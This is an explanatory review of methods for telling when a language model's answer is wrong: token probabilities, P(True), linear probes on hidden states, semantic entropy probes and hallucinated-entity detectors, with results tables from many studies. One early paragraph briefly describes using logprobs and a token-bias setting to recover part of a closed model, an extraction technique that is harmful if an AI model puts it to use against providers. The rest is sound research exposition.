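| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Official guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off | Implied by official guide |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | Official page |
| Gemini 3.X | No | Forum reply, apparently from staff |
| Gemini 4 | Probably not | Inference from Gemini 3.X |
| Open-weight models that the user runs | Yes, for every token in the vocabulary | The user has the weights |

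None of these pages includes a reason for the change. OpenAI's error message is just a rule, and "working as intended" only confirms that the change was deliberate. One plausible guess is that companies want to make their models harder to copy, since token probabilities are more informative than text for training an imitation. Token probabilities can also expose parts of the model directly. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used logprobs, together with a setting that makes selected tokens more likely, to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models. Companies may also see little value in a probability that a hidden chain of reasoning has already pushed close to one.

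On models without logprobs, a user can still approximate P(True) by requesting the verdict repeatedly and taking the fraction that are "True". With 20 verdicts, an estimate near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.10. This takes 20 requests instead of one, but if the model reasons before each verdict, the estimate averages over 20 chains of reasoning, while a single logprob reflects only one.

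## How do probes read uncertainty from hidden states?

A model computes token probabilities from only the last layer's hidden state at each position. Someone with activation access can also read the hidden states from earlier layers, and any of them might contain a sign that the answer is wrong. The numbers in these states aren't labeled with what they represent, so researchers train a probe to find the pattern.

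### Training a probe

Most probes follow roughly the same recipe.

1. Collect answers. Ask the model questions with known answers, take the greedy answer to each, and save the hidden states.
2. Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers usually leave out refusals.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, typically by training a probe at each candidate place and keeping the one that does best on a separate set of validation questions.
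4. Fit a logistic classifier to the hidden states from that place.
5. Test it on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

If a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, and the weights were 2 and 1 with b = −0.5, the total would be 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.4, and the probe would give the answer a 0.80 probability of being right. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gave to the true label (right or wrong). In this example, the loss is 0.22 if the answer was right and 1.62 if it was wrong.

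Real hidden states are much longer, with 4,096 numbers in a typical model of seven or eight billion parameters. A probe trained on 1,000 answers therefore has more weights than examples. It can almost always separate the right training answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the marks are random, so it should be judged only on new questions. Researchers also limit overfitting, for instance by penalizing large weights or by stopping training when validation results no longer improve.

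A useful probe needs little training data if the test questions resemble the training questions. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on five models and seven datasets. Performance on familiar datasets became useful at around 128 to 256 marked answers, and more data brought only modest gains. Small neural networks improved on the logistic classifier when the input was one or a few summary numbers, but barely helped with full hidden states. The source of the marks mattered more than the type of classifier. Probes trained on a language model's marks had higher AUROCs than probes trained on marks based on word overlap, although part of that advantage may come from testing against the same judge's marks.

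A simpler method skips the fitting and takes the average difference between right and wrong answers as a direction:

d = average h of right answers − average h of wrong answers

The score for a new answer is d · h, where h is its hidden state and d is the average hidden state of right answers minus that of wrong answers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this approach in 2023 on simple true and false statements. It has no settings to tune, so it suits small samples, but it doesn't account for how much each number in the hidden state varies for unrelated reasons. Suppose right answers average (3, 1) and wrong answers average (1, 0), so that d = (2, 1). If the first number has a standard deviation of 4 within each group and the second only 0.5, the second is far more informative, yet d gives it half the weight of the first. With independent, normally distributed numbers, the score would have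 an AUROC of 0.67, while the best weighting would reach 0.93. Rescaling every number to the same spread would fix this example, but it wouldn't account for correlations between the numbers, as a fitted classifier can.

### Reading at the answer itself

A probe can read the hidden state at many different tokens in a long reply. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", earlier probes would typically have read the last token of the reply or the last token of the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead read the exact answer tokens, here "Hartford". These are the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. A language model finds them automatically.

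The table gives AUROCs for two of the paper's four models. WinoBias tests whether occupational stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. The bottom row uses the lowest token score within the exact answer, without a probe.

| Where the probe reads | Mistral-7B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Math | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
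| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| No probe | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Probes worked best at the exact answer token in every column, though the gain in AUROC over the last token ranged from 0.14 on TriviaQA for Mistral to 0.02 for Llama. The top row shows probes at the end of the question, before the model has chosen an answer. These probes can only estimate how likely the model is to get this sort of question right, yet they reach an AUROC of 0.76 or 0.77 on TriviaQA, so a good part of what probes detect is the difficulty of the question.

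### Predicting the spread without sampling

Marking answers requires reference answers, which don't exist for most questions that users ask. The semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues are trained without them. For each training question, the researchers saved a hidden state from the greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low at the threshold that minimized the variation within the two groups, and trained a logistic classifier to predict a question's group from the hidden state. The trained probe can estimate how much the model's answers would vary in meaning from a single answer, or even from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

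In the later layers, these probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes that read the hidden state before the model answered did only slightly worse. To check whether the probe's estimates changed with the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions together with a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

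On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probes scored very well even in early layers, but these scores may overstate how well they detect uncertainty. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, which leaves little room for answers to differ in meaning, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the question type.

Semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from a dataset used in training. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Computing semantic entropy from the ten samples still worked better than predicting it with a probe. Semantic entropy is low when a model repeats the same wrong answer, so a probe that predicts it more accurately will assign lower uncertainty to these errors.

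Probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct can beat sampling in some settings. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) trained a probe on hidden states from four models, with three to eight billion parameters, as they answered TriviaQA questions and then judged their own answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.74 to 0.83 for P(True).

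### Flagging invented names in long answers

A biography or legal summary can contain dozens of facts, and one score for the whole text wouldn't show a reader which are false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a probe that scores every token as the model writes, to detect invented entities such as names, dates and citations. The probe applies the logistic formula above to each token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model.

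Claude Sonnet 4 produced the training labels using web search. It identified the entities in each reply, looked for evidence and marked each one as supported or not. An error often affects only part of an entity. For example, only the final "02" in "born in 2002" might be wrong. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token separately to scoring each entity by its highest-scoring token. If the tokens of a name score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the name scores 0.9.

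Obeso and colleagues also tried a stronger version, which adds small trainable components (LoRA adapters) to the model's layers. The table compares the AUROCs of both probes with the best of three uncertainty scores: perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy. HealthBench contains medical questions that call for long replies. The training data included neither HealthBench nor the MATH problems.

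| Test set | Llama 8B: best uncertainty score | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Llama 70B: best uncertainty score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

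The probes' advantage was largest on long answers. On short answers from the smaller model, plain token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe. The LoRA probe did best throughout, but its adapters can change what the model writes. Penalizing departures from the original model's token probabilities kept that change close to zero on the 8B model, and the LoRA probe trained this way had an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact.

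These AUROCs are still too low for a reliable alarm. On LongFact, the LoRA probe on the 70B model caught 72% of the unsupported entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 entities were unsupported, the probe would flag 72 of them and 90 supported ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, to stop the model when a score rose too high. Stopping it often enough to reduce errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

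The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labeling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same process labeled the long-answer test sets, so the AUROCs on those sets partly measure agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong.

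### Recall is not the same as truth

Invented names may be among the easier errors to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two kinds of mistake. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, a model with no information about her might answer Portland. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it might answer Chicago, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training data. The same association produces a correct answer when the model is asked where Obama studied. The paper argues that hidden states mainly show whether the model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, and the model does this for both the wrong and the right Chicago answer.

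To separate the two kinds of error, they had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete about 12,300 factual sentences each. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. About 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

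The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

| Method | Llama: associated errors | Llama: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
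| Answer's token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views (bottom row) contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. A probe could reach a high AUROC on such data largely by recognizing obscure subjects. On associated errors, page views and token probability were no better than guessing, while the best probe was weakly predictive.

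Associated errors matter more in practice than their overall share suggests, because they are concentrated in subjects that people ask about. They made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least-viewed subjects and about 30% on the most-viewed subjects, where 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors.

The same overlap made it harder to teach the model to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. But it refused only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% for questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions only to 33%.

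Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, since the researchers selected these errors for their heavy reliance on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found that corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name, or of the last token, affected both in similar ways. Their last-token probe read the final layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signals mostly in the middle to later layers, so a probe on one of those layers might score somewhat higher than 0.69. Cheang and colleagues tested only short factual completions by two small models.

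Orgad and colleagues found a similar weakness using a different method. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, then trained probes on the hidden states of one greedy answer to predict the pattern among the 30. The probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. It seems easier to tell from hidden states that a model is guessing than that it is confidently wrong.

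### Two sources of the signal

A probe can also rely on different information for different answers. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They then blocked attention to the key words in the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". This changed the probe's prediction for some answers, where they call its signal question-anchored, but not for others, where they call it answer-anchored.

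Two further tests supported the division. When the researchers replaced the subject of a question with one from another question, the verdict changed much more often in the question-anchored cases. When they removed the question and passed only the answer through the model, the answer-anchored verdicts hardly changed.

"Columbia" is neither right nor wrong without a question, so the answer-anchored signal in that last result can't come from checking the answer against what was asked. It more likely reflects features of the text that tend to accompany errors, such as an unfamiliar name or an unusual combination of details.

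The question-anchored signal was more common for well-known subjects and for questions that the models answered accurately, while the answer-anchored signal was more common for obscure subjects. This fits the distinction between recalling and guessing. But Cheang and colleagues found associated errors mainly on popular subjects, and information flowed from question to answer as strongly for those errors as for correct answers. The question-anchored signal can therefore be strong even when the recalled association doesn't answer the question.

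Luo and colleagues used the distinction to build better detectors. A separate probe could tell from the hidden states which signal applied, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 on three of the models. They trained one error probe for each kind of case and combined the two:

P(error) = π × P_Q(error) + (1 − π) × P_A(error)

Here π is the estimated probability that the case is question-anchored. If π is 0.8 and the two probes give 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 0.80. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, this method raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81. Combining two ordinary probes gave 0.79, and choosing between the specialized probes at random gave 0.69, so the gain came mostly from matching the probe to the case. A second method strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question before the probe reads the hidden states, and it reached 0.83. Across two models and four datasets, its AUROC was 0.03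 to 0.09 higher than an ordinary probe's.

### New subjects and formats

A probe can learn a shortcut that works only on its training data. For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, and a model gets 80% of the history and 30% of the chemistry right. A probe that detected only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.75 on the full dataset, but its AUROC on the history questions alone would be 0.5.

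Actual drops can be about as large. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B's hidden states from one dataset and tested them on others. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, instead of the logistic classifier. The sentences in Winogrande take common sense to interpret.

| Tested on | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on Winogrande |
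|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Winogrande | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The probes transferred partly between the two sets of factual questions and barely at all to or from common-sense questions. Adding a second training dataset didn't reliably help. A probe trained on both SQuAD and Winogrande scored 0.66 on TriviaQA, about the same as one trained on SQuAD alone.

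Orgad and colleagues found more apparent transfer across ten datasets, but little remained after they subtracted the AUROC available from the answer's token scores alone, except among tasks that call for similar skills. They also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still a signal, but a user with no marked answers from the new dataset wouldn't know to reverse it.

A probe's accuracy can fall as much when the statements come from a different source as when they cover a different subject. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences made from templates, where a false sentence might give hydrogen an atomic number of 34. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got an average accuracy of 83% on topics left out of the training data. With false sentences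 that the model itself found plausible, accuracy fell to 74%, or 77% if the probes were trained on similar sentences. Accuracy was 55% to 60% on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

The last test was unusually strict because Servedio and colleagues used only questions that the model got right about half the time. A probe therefore gained nothing from knowing which questions were hard, as it can on most other datasets. The result doesn't predict a probe's AUROC on ordinary questions well, but it is good evidence that this kind of probe has trouble judging whether a particular answer is correct.

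Some inputs survive a change of dataset better than others. Srey and colleagues found that raw hidden states and attention patterns did best on familiar data but lost much of their lead on new datasets, especially when the task changed as well. Compact summaries held up better. One of them, circular variance, measures how much the direction of the hidden state changes from layer to layer:

circular variance = 1 − length of the average of (h ÷ length of h) over all layers

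A probe can take as input a measure of how much the hidden state's direction varies across layers. The measure is 0 if every layer's hidden state points the same way, and 1 if half point one way and half the opposite way. It discards most information about the topic, so the probe has fewer shortcuts to learn. The inputs that transferred best were either such measures combined with the entropy of the token probabilities, or the ten highest token probabilities at each position. More flexible classifiers generally transferred worse.

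Simply adding probability features to a hidden state is less dependable. Ha and Vo found that it usually helped on new datasets but sometimes hurt, apparently because the classifier gave too little weight to four or five useful features among 4,096 others.

Probes have more trouble with a change of format when the new answers are long. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below specialized probes when tested on long ones. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of specialized probes when tested on short ones. Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 short benchmark answers and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. On average, the best of these probes were competitive with methods that need no training, including semantic entropy from five samples. But the ranking changed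 with the model and the subject, and some combinations gave results close to guessing.

How well probes perform can depend on the prompt, even when the questions are the same. Srey and colleagues asked two models to answer directly, after a one-sentence explanation, or after longer reasoning. Probes generally did worst with the one-sentence explanation, and longer reasoning only partly restored their performance. Results from short, direct answers therefore may not predict how well probes would work on a reasoning model.

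### What a probe costs

Most of the effort of using a probe goes into preparing it, since running it takes very little computation. A logistic probe on an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4,000 multiplications for each token it reads, while the model performs billions to produce that token.

The number of labels a probe needs depends on the design. A few hundred marked answers may be enough for one dataset, but Dakhmouche and colleagues used nearly 100,000 training questions for their multiple-choice experiments. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 replies for their main probes, though 2,000 for each of three other models gave similar results. For every long reply, a capable model had to search the web for evidence about the names and dates it contained. Semantic entropy probes need no reference answers, but they require ten samples for every training question.

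A new model needs a new probe because the weights in *w* refer to positions in one model's hidden states, and the same position in another model's states can mean something else. The states can also differ in length, with 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the data can be reused, because a label on a passage of text remains valid whichever model reads it. In one test, a probe for a Mistral model did nearly as well with labeled text from Llama as with text from Mistral. If a developer updates a model without changing its size, the old probe will still produce numbers, but checking whether those numbers are still informative requires a new set of marked answers.

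Training a probe also requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer of a closed model can train one for it. An outsider could run the closed model's answers through an open model and probe that model instead, but the probe would then use the open model's hidden states.

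## How much do hidden states add once the outputs are fully used?

Researchers usually compare a probe with one output score at a time, such as semantic entropy or the answer's token probability. But an auditor without activation access can combine the answer's text, the model's stated confidence, agreement among repeated samples and, where the API returns them, token probabilities. Activation access is useful only for what hidden states add to that combination. Estimates of this gain range from almost nothing to a great deal, depending largely on how strong the output-based baseline is.

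### Right answers that the model never gives

The best case for hidden states comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They tested models for hidden knowledge, which someone can read from the hidden states but not from the outputs. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and compute

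K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K is an AUROC computed within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. K depends on the scoring method, so the same model can have a low K when its token probabilities supply the scores and a high K when a probe does. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some function of its internal computations reaches a clearly higher average K than every function of its token probabilities.

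One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores of six answers for Gemma 2 9B. Two answers are right and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Right? | Sequence probability | Length-normalized probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
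| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would answer BMW about three times out of four. When asked to judge the answers, it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same high score. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

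The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions for each of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples at temperature 1. A larger model from another family marked the answers, and the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates if the tested model had never produced it.

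The probe had a higher average K than the best output score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, for example a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't raise it by recognizing which questions are hard, a shortcut that inflates many other probe results.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. That share falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the right answer a probability below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the model gave more than a hundred distinct answers on average to spouse questions, for example, and a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

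The probe is much less useful for getting better answers out of the model. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to pick the best of the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Gemma gained only one percentage point, although it had the largest gap in K. Average accuracy would have been 32.0% if the missing reference answers had been added to the candidates. A probe can only score answers it is given, so even the developer can't use it to extract a fact that the model never writes.

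### Was the comparison fair?

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They compared it with three output scores that required no training: the sequence probability, its length-normalized form and P(True). In early tests they also asked the models to state their confidence, but they dropped this method because it performed badly.

This matters because the definition requires the probe to beat every function of the token probabilities, including trained ones. In the Volvo example, we can combine the scores by adding five times the sequence probability to P(True) and subtracting five times the length-normalized probability. "Volvo Buses" then scores 0.975 and "Volvo" 0.436, ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.415 and "BMW" at 0.381, with the other two far below. This puts all eight pairs in the right order without using hidden states. We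 chose the weights after seeing the answers, so they would probably fail on other questions. But a classifier trained on 2,000 questions could learn better weights, and the experiment did not include one.

The 40% gap is not a lower bound on hidden knowledge, because a better method of reading the outputs could narrow it. The paper's closest response is that one successful internal function is enough to demonstrate hidden knowledge. That answers a different objection, that someone might build a better probe, which could only widen the gap.

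Gekhman and colleagues checked whether the probe was reading knowledge from the model rather than learning the facts in training. They removed overlaps between the training and test questions, and found that half as much training data gave nearly the same performance. They also trained the probe on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing the right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. This encouraged the probe to distinguish between answers to the same question rather than between familiar and unfamiliar questions. These precautions give good evidence that the information is in the model, but they don't establish that it is missing from the outputs.

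The choice of output score greatly affected the measured gap. P(True) had a higher K than the two probability scores in every test, which is why Llama's gap was small. Without P(True), the same model would have appeared to have far more hidden knowledge.

Other results have the same imbalance. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labeled examples often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's written answers do. This held for language models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model, and especially for less common statistics. In some tests the linear model had no labeled data for the statistic it was estimating, so it can't simply have learned that statistic's typical values. Still, the language model's written answers could be systematically too high or too low, and a few dozen labeled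 examples would be enough to correct that too.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 labeled questions to find the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, choosing the multiple-choice option that scored highest along this direction was 38 to 52 percentage points more accurate than choosing the option with the highest length-normalized probability. The baseline was again untrained, and it scored each option without showing the model the others. They also used a direction learned from multiple-choice science questions to pick among a model's own free-form answers to TriviaQA. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from greedy decoding. They attribute this to the difference in format between the short answers used to learn the direction and the model's own answers, which varied in length.

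### Combining the outputs first

A fairer test trains a classifier on all the output information, then adds the hidden states and measures the improvement. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the added value as

gain = AUROC(outputs + hidden states) − AUROC(outputs)

Their output baseline has five parts:

- the answer itself, such as the option letter
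- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- generation signals, including token probabilities and agreement among samples
- the prompt.

Li, Ma and Wang train a logistic classifier on each part, then train a second-level classifier to combine the five scores. The version with hidden states adds a score from a probe and is otherwise identical. They train the second-level classifier on scores for questions that the first-level classifiers were not trained on, so that overfitting doesn't inflate a part's weight. They also check that no single part beats the combination by more than 0.02, because a badly built combination would make hidden states look more valuable than they are.

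The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalog identifier. In the other task, it answers multiple-choice questions. We calculated the last column of the table ourselves, dividing the gain by the difference between a perfect AUROC of 1 and the output baseline.

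| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) | 24% |
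| Llama, multiple choice, with full reply in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 (0.026 to 0.052) | 17% |

Hidden states helped slightly in every row. On recall, a probe with an AUROC of 0.915 added only 0.004 to what the outputs already provided.

The recall result is weak evidence about hidden states in general, because the task was too easy for the output baseline. A reply counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist in the catalog. If a model described cross-site scripting as CWE-89, the identifier for SQL injection, the reply would still count as right, because CWE-89 exists. So the classifier only had to detect invented identifiers, which a user could do without any classifier by looking them up. The same identifiers could also appear in both the training and the test data, and for Qwen a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983.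 The combined baseline reached 0.989, so hidden states could have added at most 0.011.

The difference between 0.004 and 0.039 seems to come mostly from this ceiling, since the hidden states removed about a sixth of the remaining ranking errors in both cases (last column). The multiple-choice figures are more relevant to ordinary use because the label there is whether the answer is correct.

Llama's multiple-choice results also show how easily a baseline can omit useful information. The original baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the rest of the reply. Qwen usually replied with just a letter, whereas Llama explained its choice. Adding Llama's full reply raised the baseline from 0.747 to 0.769 and cut the gain from hidden states by a third, while the combined score hardly changed. Part of what the hidden states seemed to add was therefore already in the reply text. Removing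 the generation signals from both classifiers increased the gain for both models, but only because the output baseline got worse.

The gain also depends on how researchers read the hidden states. With a small neural network instead of the logistic probe, Qwen's gain on multiple choice fell from 0.029 to 0.005, and the interval included zero. On recall, Li, Ma and Wang rewrote each identifier as a separate statement that it exists in the catalog and probed the model on those statements. This raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but its gain over the outputs rose only to 0.004. They used a single layer, fixed in advance at 70% of the model's depth, so a search over layers might find a somewhat larger gain.

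The first two columns may be the most useful to an outsider. On multiple choice, the trained output baseline came within about 0.01 of the hidden-state probe for Qwen, and within 0.02 for Llama once the baseline included the full reply. An auditor with about 1,750 marked questions and access to token probabilities could therefore do almost as well as someone who trained a probe. With text-only access, the auditor couldn't use token probabilities but could still use the other parts of the baseline, along with agreement among samples.

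### Asking the model follow-up questions

An auditor can also create new output signals by asking the model follow-up questions about its answer. Dylan Sam, Marc Finzi and Zico Kolter (2025) ask a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, record the probability of "yes" for each, and train a linear classifier on these probabilities to predict whether the answer is correct. They report that this often works better than a linear probe on the hidden states.

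P(True), the simplest version, uses one question and no training. A longer list of follow-up questions can be more informative, even if the model's replies aren't honest or calibrated. Suppose that when asked whether it is sure of its answer, a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.95 whether the answer is right or wrong. If it also assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 for right answers and 0.7 for wrong ones when asked whether an expert would agree, the classifier can ignore the first reply and use the second. Each follow-up question also makes the model process its answer again, so the replies can reflect information that didn't influence the original answer.

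This kind of classifier uses token probabilities as features, so it is the trained output scorer that Gekhman and colleagues' experiment lacked. It would be a natural comparison on their 1,700 questions, where a single follow-up question already did better than the other output scores.

The method takes far fewer requests if the API returns logprobs. Without them, the auditor has to estimate each probability by asking the same question repeatedly. With 40 follow-up questions and 20 replies to each, assessing one answer would take 800 requests.

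### Confabulation, physics and long reasoning

Other studies from 2026 used different baselines, and most found modest gains. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined what happens just before a model starts to answer. A model that can't answer a question may refuse or confabulate, meaning it invents an answer without any sign that it is wrong. Kazei compared probes with classifiers that saw only the question's words, length and subject area, and whether a person had labeled it as obscure.

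On Kazei's own set of 784 questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best question-based classifier. It did 3.0 points better on questions about events before the model's training cutoff and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions alone. Results varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. Without the question-based classifiers for comparison, the probe would have looked much better, because questions about recent events are easy to recognize and hard for the model.

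The hidden states were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate, adding 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei's explanation is that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, and the hidden state just before the first word is part of that computation. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model doesn't need to represent whether its answer is correct.

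Llama 3.2 3B was a large exception. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, its hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 24.9 points over a baseline based on the question's wording, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. This gain shows that the hidden states contain information about the model as well as the question. But the baseline didn't include the model's outputs, so the model's token probabilities or stated confidence might contain the same information.

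In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave an output score the same training as the probe. They wrote sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one set, Qwen2.5-7B had to calculate the kinetic energy of an object in a laboratory whose floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square meters. It answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 from the first version to the last. They called a set sensitive if the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65, which happened in half of the sets.

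A probe on the hidden states before the answer predicted which sets of four problem versions were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760, and a classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues compared the two on the same resampled data and concluded that they perform on par. However, with only 135 sets, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 0.03. Less informative baselines did worse, including a classifier on the problem's words, which reached 0.651. Sensitivity is also an unusual target, since a set can be sensitive even if the model answers all four versions correctly.

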